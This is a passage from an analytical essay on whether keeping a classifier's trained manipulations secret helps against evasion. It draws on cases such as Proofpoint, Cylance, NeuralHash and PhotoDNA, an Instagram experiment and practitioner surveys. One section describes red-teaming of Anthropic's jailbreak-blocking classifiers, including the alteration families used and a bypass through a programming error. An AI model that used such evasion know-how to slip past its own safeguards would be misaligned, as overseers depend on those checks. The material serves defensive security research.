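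The defender can sometimes widen the set of manipulations covered. According to *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein showed in 2020 that certificates against faint noise and against concentrated changes together yield a certificate for a family of distance measures between them. For text, researchers have begun to certify classifiers against a limited number of edits. Such a certificate could cover a few typos in a spam message, but not a thorough paraphrase.

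Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates don't yet make a system secure, partly because people misread them. A certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but not that it is right. A classifier that labels everything as legitimate mail would get a certificate for every message. A message that a spammer has already altered can also get a certificate for the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the argument that a partial guarantee is better than none, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections.

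They also recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, because an attacker can use the certified distance to work out where to search. But they want the software behind certificates to be open so outsiders can audit it. This policy is similar to publishing a filter's design while withholding its confidence scores, and it doesn't require keeping the trained set secret.

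### When the attack set is too large to list

In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed a detector for hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that attackers know the detector's details. They also assume that the defender doesn't know which attack is coming, since there are too many possible attacks to list, perhaps infinitely many.

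The defense relies on the fact that most useful attacks preserve a post's meaning, because a post that loses its meaning no longer serves the attacker's purpose. A language model rewrites each incoming post several times without changing its meaning, and the detector averages its scores for the original and all the rewrites. A misspelling that fools the detector in the original may disappear in the rewrites, even if nobody had listed it as a possible manipulation.

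Chai and colleagues also give a lower bound on how often this works. If there are $N$ rewrites, the chance of a correct answer is at least

$$1-\frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\delta$ is the distance between their expected value and the cut-off. With $\sigma=0.3$, $\delta=0.2$ and nine rewrites, the bound is 77.5%. But it assumes that the versions' errors are independent and that the expected score is on the correct side of the cut-off. If an attacker finds a phrasing whose rewrites also look harmless, adding more rewrites only makes the wrong answer more certain. The bound is therefore no guarantee against an attacker who has planned for the rewriting.

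The full detector combines weighted scores from five language classifiers. Both the classifiers and the component that sets the weights are trained on known attacks. On a collection of 6,425 tweets about news events, three known attacks that changed characters, words or sentences succeeded 10.6% of the time. A fourth attack, which was not used in training, succeeded 13.2% of the time. This gap of 2.6 percentage points is much smaller than the gaps for images.

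The fourth attack was not much like Base64, however, because it changed the most influential parts of a post at several levels, and the detector had already trained on changes at each of those levels. But it was also the strongest of the four against an undefended classifier, so the comparison may overstate the effect of novelty. All four were existing attacks, and Chai and colleagues did not design one to exploit the rewriting step. Their results are good evidence that a defender can cover many variations without listing them, but weaker evidence about how well the defense would work against a determined attacker who has read the paper.

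### Inferring the trained set from queries

Even if the defender hides the list of manipulations, an attacker may be able to infer it from the classifier's answers. Seong Joon Oh and colleagues showed in 2018 that someone who can only query a neural network can often infer details of its architecture and training. They did not try to infer which manipulations a classifier had trained on, but the results of Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this would sometimes be easy.

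The two adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifiers in the earlier table have almost the same accuracy on unaltered pictures, 54.5% and 56.1%. But under one of the eight unseen attacks, which alters pictures in the compressed form that JPEG files use, the classifier trained on faint noise is right 6.9% of the time and the other 39.7%. On 20 such pictures, the first would get one or two right and the second about eight, so an attacker who had similar classifiers for comparison could usually tell which was which.

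That calculation is optimistic for the attacker, because Kaufmann and colleagues used each classifier's own weights to prepare the pictures. An attacker without the weights would have to prepare them on a surrogate model, which would probably make the difference less clear. Testing 20 pictures for each of 20 kinds of change would also take 400 queries, which a provider might notice.

The attacker could also draw the wrong conclusion about the training. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a recent network with no adversarial training, classified 39.1% of warped pictures correctly, compared with 11.8% for the ResNet-50 trained on faint noise. Someone who saw only the answers might think that ConvNeXt had trained on warping. This mistake hardly matters to an attacker, who can use queries to test directly which manipulations work.

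### The missing trial

The direct test of secrecy would be to give the trained set to a randomly chosen half of a group of comparable attackers and measure how much better that half does against the same classifier. No well-known study has done this. Most of the experiments with images gave every attacker the classifier's weights, which makes a list of the trained manipulations largely unnecessary. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports tests of a detector of hidden AI training. After retraining, the detector caught every evasion strategy it had seen. It caught only 43 to 87% of unseen strategies when evaders had its internals, compared with 59 to 100% in earlier rounds that used different strategies.

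A useful trial would give every attacker the same query limit and record how many queries each one needed, since secrecy may delay attackers without stopping them. It should also use several classifiers trained on different sets of manipulations, because a single set might happen to omit the first trick everyone tries. AI agents could stand in for human attackers, and copies of the same agent could differ only in whether they have seen the trained set.

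The number of attackers needed depends on how good the training is. In the earlier example of an imperfect filter, the list raised a spammer's success rate on one try from 35% to 80%. A trial with about 18 attackers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the 5% significance level. For Tramèr and Boneh's classifier trained on noise and concentrated changes, the difference would be at most three percentage points, and a trial would need about 4,000 attackers in each group to have the same chance of detecting a three-point difference.

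## Deployed classifiers that relied on secrecy

Nobody has yet run such a trial, so most evidence about secrecy in practice comes from companies that kept a classifier secret until outsiders worked it out. Four cases are well documented in public: an email filter, an antivirus program and two systems for recognising known images of child abuse. The companies mostly hid a whole model or algorithm rather than just a list of manipulations, so the cases are better evidence about how such secrets get out than about how much a leaked list would help an attacker.

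### Proofpoint's exposed scores

Proofpoint, which filters email for other companies, kept its spam model private, but the filter wrote numerical scores into message headers, the technical lines that few recipients read. Researchers at Silent Break Security collected these scores, trained a copy of the model on them, and used what they learned from the copy to get messages past the live filter. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* lists this as a research exercise, not a criminal attack. The official record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, links to slides from the researchers' 2019 talk at the DerbyCon security conference.

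The US standards agency NIST published the flaw on 30 March 2020. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity at 3.7 out of 10. The company said the copied score was an intermediate result that didn't block spam by itself, and that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a newer engine, which adjusts its scoring continually and separately for each recipient, so an attacker would have no single model to copy. Proofpoint recommended a setting that keeps scored messages from going back to outside senders, and said customers could also remove the scores from the headers without making the filter less effective.

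The scores were mainly there to inform customers, so closing this leak was easy, although each customer had to do it. It's harder to judge how much the frequent updates helped. A new rule to block a recent mailing may not change how the model scores most words, in which case a week-old copy of the model is still useful. The researchers got past the live filter, but Proofpoint gave no figures for how quickly a copy goes out of date.

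### Cylance's general bypass

Cylance's antivirus program used a neural network to decide whether a file was malicious. The Australian firm Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered the product and found that the network relied too heavily on a few features, which let the firm disguise malware without rewriting it. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Skylight reported that the disguise worked on all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

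Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019. According to Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Skylight hadn't told Cylance beforehand, although researchers normally notify the company first. Cylance sent customers an automatic patch on 21 July, so attackers had about three days to use the findings against unpatched machines. Nobody knows whether any attackers had found the flaw earlier.

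Cylance said its own tests had produced a working bypass only 50% of the time. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, wrote in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that the difference was unimportant because an attacker would need little effort either way. The patch added checks for tampering, made the model less likely to give a few features too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance called the flaw "fully remediated", but the center thought attackers could almost certainly still bypass the product by manipulating the remaining features, and that the same method of analysis would probably work on other companies' machine-learning products.

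The patch closed one gap and made similar ones harder to find. Keeping the model secret had not prevented the discovery of the first gap, because Cylance's program ran on customers' computers, where outsiders could study it for as long as they liked.

### Apple's NeuralHash

The other two systems use perceptual hashes, which turn each image into a short string of numbers. Similar images should get the same string or a close one. A company can then check uploads against a database of hashes of known abuse images without holding those images. Apple said its version was not a classifier, but the system had to recognise altered copies of an image, so its designers still had to decide which alterations to prepare for.

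Apple announced NeuralHash in early August 2021 as part of a plan to check photos uploaded to iCloud. Apple was open about the alterations. Its *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) lists slight cropping, resizing and conversion from colour to black and white. In a separate threat review, Apple (2021) added transcoding (saving the image in another format).

Apple also said that the algorithm would be part of the phone's operating system, where security researchers could inspect it. It planned to encrypt the database of hashes and hide whether any particular photo had matched. Its servers would run a second, independent hash, which Apple did not name.

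The algorithm was already on phones in iOS 14.3, released in December 2020, but it attracted no public notice for eight months. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports that a developer using the name Asuhariet Yvgar posted a reconstruction of it on 18 August. That was about two weeks after people first had a reason to look for the code. Within hours of the posting, according to a news report quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), somebody else had produced a collision, which is a pair of different images with the same hash. Apple replied that the reconstructed version was not the final one.

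Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argues that the collision was unsurprising and changed little. That is fair about false accusations, because Apple had planned for forced matches. It would have ignored accounts with fewer than about 30 matches, checked the rest with a second hash, and had people look at the images before reporting anyone. But these precautions don't help against evasion, because an altered image that no longer matches NeuralHash never reaches the second hash or the reviewers.

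Publishing the list of alterations let outsiders check it. The same day, Schneier (2021) reported in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* that early tests contradicted one of the items. In November, Struppek and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* that the system was open to many attacks, "some of them trivial", and shouldn't be installed in its current state.

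Apple eventually withdrew the plan after criticism of its privacy and security. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that the hash remains on Apple devices for an undisclosed purpose. They tested it on photos of celebrities' faces and found that about 65% of the near-identical photos that should have shared a hash did not. They counted only exact matches, while Apple had planned to accept close ones too, so Apple's system would probably have missed fewer. A newer version, which appeared on Mac computers in early 2024 without explanation, had very similar rates of false matches. Apple reproduced the researchers' results and told them it was looking for solutions.

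### Microsoft's PhotoDNA

Microsoft kept PhotoDNA's design secret for much longer. It began developing the system with Dartmouth College in 2009 because offenders were resizing known images or adding small marks to avoid exact matching. Microsoft said publicly that PhotoDNA overcame such changes, but it kept the algorithm secret and has never disclosed how close two hashes must be to count as a match, which determines how much alteration the system tolerates.

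Microsoft's *PhotoDNA FAQ* describes an application process for the online version, in which a third party vets each applicant. Such caution is normal in this field. Caudill (2021) notes that scanning for abuse images has traditionally depended heavily on obscurity, and that Dropbox refuses to reveal anything meaningful about how it scans. One reason for this secrecy is that offenders want to know which images are already in the database. A company can keep that information secret even if everyone knows how the matching works.

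More than 150 organisations used PhotoDNA, and makers of forensic tools built it into their products. As Saltzer and Schroeder would have predicted, it didn't stay secret. According to Athalye, a compiled copy leaked around the time of the NeuralHash collisions, about twelve years after development began. Anyone with the copy could compute hashes but couldn't easily see how the program produced them.

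Outsiders could then check claims they had previously taken on trust. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, found that PhotoDNA withstood compression very well but had limited tolerance for another common kind of editing. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested PhotoDNA at two settings that earlier researchers had recommended. It missed 24% of near-identical photos at the stricter setting and 18% at the looser one, although earlier studies had reported less than 1%.

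They also question a European Commission report that gives PhotoDNA's rate of false matches as at most 1 in 50 billion. Their 202,599 photos form about 20.5 billion pairs, among which they found one false match at the stricter setting and 32 at the looser one. The Commission's figure is far too low if it refers to photos, but a single false match in 20.5 billion doesn't really contradict it if it refers to pairs. Outsiders can't tell which was meant, because the estimate comes from one of PhotoDNA's creators, who didn't explain how he arrived at it.

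The full design came out in March 2026, when *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) described mathematically a function whose outputs matched PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. The researchers used this description to make altered images escape detection and harmless images match. They could also recover rough shapes from a hash, which Microsoft had said was impossible. Their attacks succeeded nearly every time and took seconds or minutes on a laptop, whereas earlier attacks had needed hours on many machines and produced only near-matches.

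That difference is the best evidence in the four cases that a secret design made attacks harder. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) also supports this. It tested PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and Facebook's openly published PDQ against attackers who could only compute hashes, and reported that all three held up well under realistic limits. The comparison is rough because the studies used different attacks and standards of success, and some of the improvement in attacks may come from better methods rather than from knowing the design.

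CyberInsider reports that Microsoft confirmed at least some of the attacks work on the current version of PhotoDNA. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe constructive discussions with the company but no repair. PhotoDNA has much the same problem as Kerckhoffs's leaked codebook, because it would be slow to replace. Someone would have to compute new hashes for every image in the shared databases, and most companies couldn't do this themselves. In the United States, as Apple pointed out, only one non-governmental organisation may legally possess the images.

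### What the four cases leave out

In all four cases, researchers found the flaw and published it. None of these accounts describes a criminal using it. Spammers who work out how a filter works have good reason to keep quiet, and when a secret holds, there is no break to report. The public record therefore leaves out both kinds of case.

The failure rate cannot be estimated from public reports without knowing what share of failures outsiders publish. Suppose 100 companies keep their filters secret and four failures are reported. Perhaps five of the secrets failed and outsiders published 80% of the failures, or perhaps 80 failed and outsiders published 5%. Researchers also tend to choose famous products, so a little-known company's filter may go unexamined for years.

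Even the results of legitimate testing often go unpublished. Steinebach notes that most evaluations of PhotoDNA came from its users, who didn't publish them. The public record could therefore make the system look better or worse than it is, depending on which results users withheld.

Case reports can still show how a secret gets out. Cylance and Apple put their systems on other people's devices, and Microsoft licensed copies to other organisations. A company that keeps its training manipulations on its own servers avoids those risks, but its situation is closer to Proofpoint's, where the secret got out through the filter's outputs.

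### Slowing down the attacker's learning

Platforms that fight abuse usually expect attackers to adapt and defend secrecy only as a way to slow them down. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how Facebook did this while running 25 billion checks a day.

"Facebook Immune System" divides an attack into four phases. The attacker first operates undetected. Facebook then notices and prepares a response. Once the response is in place, the attack stops working, but the attacker may not know it yet. Finally the attacker realises this and changes the attack, and the cycle starts again. Facebook tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two.

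Secrecy matters most in the third phase. Facebook could, for example, let a suspected phisher see the messages they had sent while hiding them from everyone else. It also tried to deceive attackers who used test accounts to check whether their messages arrived. To lengthen the fourth phase, it chose features that are expensive for attackers to change. Phishers had got around text filters by adding punctuation and pictures, so Facebook began to look at the internet addresses they were sending from. This forced them to use networks of hijacked computers, which made the attack more expensive even for phishers who knew what Facebook was looking at.

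Stein and colleagues valued speed more than accuracy, preferring a classifier with a 2% false-positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, to one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when the attack affects 100,000. Engineers could load new rules and models without restarting anything, and some models took in new data every second. The paper's one timeline of an attack shows phishing messages growing rapidly until Facebook detected them in the eighth hour, then declining as it returned stolen accounts to their owners. The timeline is evidence for responding quickly, but it doesn't show how much longer the attackers would have lasted if they had known Facebook's rules.

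Twitter's *Fighting spam with BotMaker* (2014) explains that spammers could see almost all the information available to Twitter's anti-spam systems, because the company offered the same data to outside developers. Spam researchers have expected published detection methods to become less effective. After a group bought more than 100,000 fraudulent Twitter accounts and worked out how to recognise them at registration, Guofei Gu of Texas A&M University told MIT Technology Review (2013) that spammers would learn to evade the method once they knew it. One of the group's members thought that a company would have to keep buying accounts to stay up to date. These are informed opinions, but nobody had measured the effect of publishing the method.

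#### An experiment on Instagram

A few years later, DeKoven and colleagues (2018) measured a closely related effect in *Following Their Footsteps*. They worked with Instagram to study services that sell followers and likes by logging in to their customers' accounts and using them to follow or like other people. Instagram set a daily limit for each network the services used, based where possible on ordinary users' activity, and acted only on accounts that exceeded it.

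For six weeks in 2017, it treated three groups of accounts differently. In one group, it immediately blocked every follow above the limit. In another, it let those follows through and removed them a day later. It left the third group alone for comparison. The limit was equally secret in both treated groups, which differed only in the feedback they received.

The services noticed the blocking at once, cut their activity to just below the limit, and kept testing where the limit was. They didn't react to the delayed removals. In a second experiment, Instagram applied delayed removal to 90% of the services' customers for about a week and again saw no reaction. When it switched the same accounts to blocking, the services adapted as before.

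Instagram then kept both measures running for several months, blocking likes and removing follows a day after they were made. All the services moved their likes to other networks where Instagram wasn't blocking them, and one built up a large collection of proxy addresses to do so. One service eventually stopped taking payments. Another moved its follows back to a network where Instagram was still removing them.

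This comparison is much better evidence than the case reports because it took place on a live platform, against people who were making money from the abuse. The researchers estimated that each service earned between $200,000 and $900,000 a month. A secret limit lasted almost no time when attackers could see each verdict, but apparently lasted for months when they couldn't. However, the comparison covered only a handful of services, and they may have cared less about follows than about likes. One service, which earned most of its money from likes, took three weeks to react even to blocked likes.

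A mail provider can't copy the method directly. Instagram could undo a follow a day later with little harm, but a phishing message does its damage once somebody reads it. The provider could accept a message and then quietly withhold it, as Facebook did, but a spammer who owns one of the receiving mailboxes would soon find out. Delayed feedback suits abuse that builds up gradually, such as fake followers and reviews.

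None of these accounts shows how long an attacker's knowledge of a filter stays useful when its owner keeps retraining it, a question Lowd and Meek left open. Facebook and Proofpoint both changed their rules quickly, but neither published a comparison with slower updates.

### Classifiers that guard language models

AI companies now face the same choice with the classifiers that protect their language models. Users try to get forbidden information out of a model with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built for its Claude models. One classifier reads the user's input and another reads the model's answer as it appears, and either can stop the exchange.

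Anthropic trained both classifiers on text written by other language models. The process starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. The part about chemical weapons, for instance, lists explaining high-school chemistry as permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals as forbidden. A model writes questions and answers on each subject, which are then altered so that the classifiers also learn to recognise disguised requests.

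The paper discloses much of this. An appendix contains the full constitutions, and the main text names the kinds of alteration: translation, paraphrase, changes to the model's standing instructions, known jailbreaking techniques and combinations of these. It also explains that Anthropic gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it invent new ones, including attacks spread over several messages. According to a footnote, however, the company left out certain details "to preserve system security".

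A reader of the paper therefore knows which broad families of manipulation the classifiers were trained on, but not the specific manipulations or how thorough the training was. The published constitutions help honest users, such as a chemistry teacher who wants to see which questions should be acceptable. An attacker learns less from them, because anyone seeking help with chemical weapons already knows that the subject is forbidden.

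#### Testing by outsiders

Before publishing, Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced testers, to attack an early version through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. They could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten dangerous questions. Anthropic was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly all such questions, because someone without expertise would need many reliable answers to build a weapon.

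The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When Anthropic required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, nobody got more than six answers. One report at first looked like a complete success, but it resulted from a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had triggered. Attackers could have used that error without knowing anything about the training data.

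The early version also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version increased refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points. With it, the system refused more than 95% of test jailbreaks that Sharma and colleagues had kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without the classifiers. This suggests that the training carried over to unlisted manipulations far better than it did in most of the image experiments. However, those jailbreaks came from an automated test, and a determined person may write one that is less like the training examples.

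Anthropic has continued to use outside testers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank the British and American government institutes for AI security, the research organisation FAR.AI and participants recruited through HackerOne for attacking versions of a newer system. Such testing gives the company some of the benefit of outside scrutiny without requiring it to publish everything about the training.

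The published results measure the combined effect of the classifiers and the secrecy around them, so they don't show how many of the ten answers a tester could have got with the full list of alterations. Anthropic is unusually well placed to run the randomised trial described earlier, because it already recruits and pays testers, estimates their hours and scores their answers. It could require testers who see the list to keep it confidential.

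## What attackers do and what practitioners assume

Anthropic's testers were skilled, paid and patient, and most people who attack a filter are probably none of these. Critics of the full-knowledge assumption think it prepares defenders for an attacker they will rarely meet. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this objection for network intrusion detectors. It argues that attackers can't see a deployed detector's gradients and that these detectors aren't designed for outsiders to query. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. On this view, defences against gradient-based attacks take substantial resources and bring little benefit.

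According to the same paper, the most practical attacks are simple, blind changes that require no knowledge of the model and no queries. This also weakens the case for secrecy, since hiding the list of manipulations can't hinder an attacker who wouldn't have used it.

### Attackers who don't compute gradients

The best-known evidence for the objection comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). The academic and industry researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning system that looks for fake websites.

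In July 2022 alone, the detector passed some 9,000 samples to human experts because it could not classify them confidently. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. In the remaining samples, they found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades. For example, some detectors identify the company a page imitates by its logo, so leaving out the logo defeats them.

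These phishers apparently found gaps without any inside information, so a list of the trained manipulations might not have helped them much. But the 9,000 samples include only pages the detector was uncertain about. A phisher who had the model and optimised a page against it would aim for one that the detector passed with confidence, and that page would never have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, but say that nobody can prove it yet.

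Other reviews of supposed attacks support this. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined published "real-world" cases and sorted them by what limited the danger. One category is attacks that would not achieve anything a real attacker wants, and another is attacks that academics carried out without malice.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't see inside, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A provider might well notice several hundred queries, but the contest shows that attackers can use more queries to save time, and a query count leaves out the hours people spend thinking.

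Real systems can make it hard to learn anything from a query. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on repeated queries. The final output depends on several layers and is not immediate, so an attacker may not know what triggered it, or even that machine learning was involved.

Researchers have mostly ignored such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning among 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in money, and none measured human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge still has value, because such attackers are more common. A company could make the same argument for keeping its list secret, provided that knowing the list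 would have helped those attackers.

### What companies report

Surveys of practitioners show how much access companies think outsiders have. The largest is *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). Between April and July 2023, 271 people who work with AI in industry filled in an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions, 70 of them only partly. Each described one project and said whether third parties could access its training data, model, inputs and outputs.

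Only 4.1% described a system that outsiders could attack if they had the model. About another 34.6% described one that outsiders could attack by submitting inputs, without having the model. About a quarter gave outsiders no access to anything. The table compares the number of queries respondents allowed with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries allowed or needed | Respondents who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
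|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Few companies allow as many queries as most of the attacks need. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. The published query counts may also be too low. Recent papers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found these attacks less effective against live cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers test them.

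A low query limit protects a filter less when the attacker only has to find one gap. A limit of 50 queries would stop most of the attacks in the table, but the spammer facing 20 families of manipulation needed 3.5 tries on average.

The closest item in this survey to the set of manipulations a defender trains on is the training data, which 71.6% of respondents said was inaccessible and 6.6% said was public. So most companies already keep this kind of information private. However, 48.1% had further trained somebody else's model, and 88.8% used open-source code. An attacker who guesses which public model a company started from can use it as a surrogate.

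Earlier interviews suggest that many practitioners had never considered the attack, rather than having chosen to rely on secrecy. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning. Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data, and only two chose adversarial examples. One analyst was more worried about targeted phishing and ordinary malware, and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

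For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups. Seven doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability to attack their models, and nine believed that techniques they already used worked as defences. Two of the answers relied on secrecy. A cybersecurity worker could not imagine evasion in practice because the company kept its development fairly closed, and someone in healthcare said an attacker would have to know exactly how the company deployed its model.

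Another interviewee had seen ordinary criminals commit semi-automated fraud by exploiting gaps in the AI or the processes around it. These criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning.

#### What practitioners can't report

Respondents can describe only the access they know about. Proofpoint's engineers, for example, might have correctly said that outsiders couldn't reach their spam model without realizing how much its scores revealed. Grosse and colleagues accept that the real threat may be higher for this reason.

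Their definition of a third party excluded the company's employees and clients. A spammer who buys an account with the mail provider is a client, so a system that looks closed in the survey may be open to anyone who can pay.

Survey respondents can't report attacks they didn't notice. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an earlier anonymous survey, concluded that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than ordinary ones. That may be true, but when an evasion works, the filter classes the message as legitimate, and few companies have someone looking for such messages.

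Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 100, how secret their company kept the way it encodes inputs and how easily it would detect an attack. The answers centred on 50, which suggested that the questions had yielded little information, so the researchers left them out. The samples are also limited, because Siva Kumar and colleagues spoke mainly to organisations in security-sensitive fields, and two multinationals refused to be interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues after assessing the risk.

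### Official guidance

The US standards institute NIST maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The NIST (2025) edition classifies them partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a talk that year, Vassilev, who co-wrote the taxonomy, divided attacker knowledge into the usual white-box, grey-box and black-box levels.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a new draft by Hamin (2026), keeps the attacker's knowledge as one of the dimensions of its taxonomy. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December. Its stated purpose is to provide a common language and inform later standards and practice guides. The spam company can use such a taxonomy to say precisely which attacker it tested against, but it still has to decide which attacker to prepare for.

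In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to increase hostile actors' speed, scale and efficiency but leave their goals much the same. This matters for secrecy indirectly, because it could shorten the time a search takes.

### Why assume more than attackers know

Proponents of the full-knowledge assumption can accept nearly all of this evidence, because they don't claim that typical attackers have full knowledge. Biggio and colleagues call their method a what-if analysis. Nobody can predict how many attacks a classifier will face or what kinds they will be, so the designer simulates the plausible ones before deployment and assesses the damage.

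Extra knowledge can't make an attacker worse off, since the attacker is free to ignore it. Let $A(K)$ be the lowest robust accuracy that an attacker with knowledge $K$ can bring about. Then

$$A(\text{everything})\ \le\ A(K)$$

for any $K$. A company that knows the left side has a floor that will hold whatever leaks.

In the earlier example of an imperfect filter, a spammer got through on one try 80% of the time with the list and 35% without it. If one spammer in twenty has the list, the average is about 37%, so 80% would be a poor forecast of how much spam gets through next week. But the company can't observe how many spammers have the list, and the average rises to 80% if somebody posts it online. Even then, the filter will still block 20%.

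Testing with a weak attack overstates a classifier's robustness. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a classifier for phishing addresses that combines many decision trees, a common design in security products. Its score changes in steps, so nudging a feature slightly usually leaves it unchanged, and an attack that estimates the gradient this way gets no useful information. Averaged over a range of attack strengths, accuracy was 98% under that attack but 36% under one that tries random changes and keeps those that help. The second attack used 150 queries per address and needed only the classifier's scores.

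This was an easier task than a real phisher's. Most of the 48 features are yes-or-no or three-way properties of an address, and the attack shifted each by up to 0.3 standard deviations, so many of the altered inputs can't correspond to any address a phisher could register. The experiment still shows how far a random search can get without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a similar approach for disguising malware, in which the attacker picks changes at random and keeps the best.

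The floor also holds only for the kinds of change the tester tried. The attackers whose phishing pages confused the commercial detector seem to have known less than researchers usually assume, but they could change far more than a few pixels.

The objection is stronger as an argument about money. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that developers won't build a defence against an attack they consider unlikely, and a small company may do better to spend its budget defending against the decades-old tricks. A limited budget affects which manipulations the company should train on first, but it doesn't justify assuming that spammers will never learn which ones it skipped.

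### How automation changes the cost of searching

Secrecy makes attackers search, so it protects less as searching gets easier. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The agency said AI was making attackers faster and more persistent and lowering their costs (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. But "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

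Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, had made a similar point three weeks earlier. In a speech quoted in Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), he said the danger came from old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale. By December the agency's tone was more urgent, and NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) described progress in frontier models as changing the risk for every organisation.

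These warnings concern computer networks in general, and the agency did not measure how quickly anyone gets past a classifier. Still, a gap in a filter's training is the kind of weakness the warnings describe. The trick that exploits it may already be well known, and the attacker only has to discover that this filter misses it.

Apruzzese and colleagues quote a comment that, in cybercrime, optimising an adversarial example takes little effort, and that most of the effort goes into building a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious common mark. This suggests that attackers would save effort on building the tool, which is programming work that AI agents now do well.

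How much time the defender loses this way depends on which step slows the attacker down. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a spammer needs two hours to prepare each new disguise and ten minutes to learn whether it got through. Hiding the list of 15 covered families then delays the spammer by an average of two and a half extra tries, or about five and a half hours. If an agent prepares each disguise in a minute, the delay drops to about half an hour.

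If the provider delays its verdict by a day, as Instagram did with follows, the extra tries take 65 hours by hand and 60 with the agent, so automation saves little time for a spammer who tries one disguise at a time.

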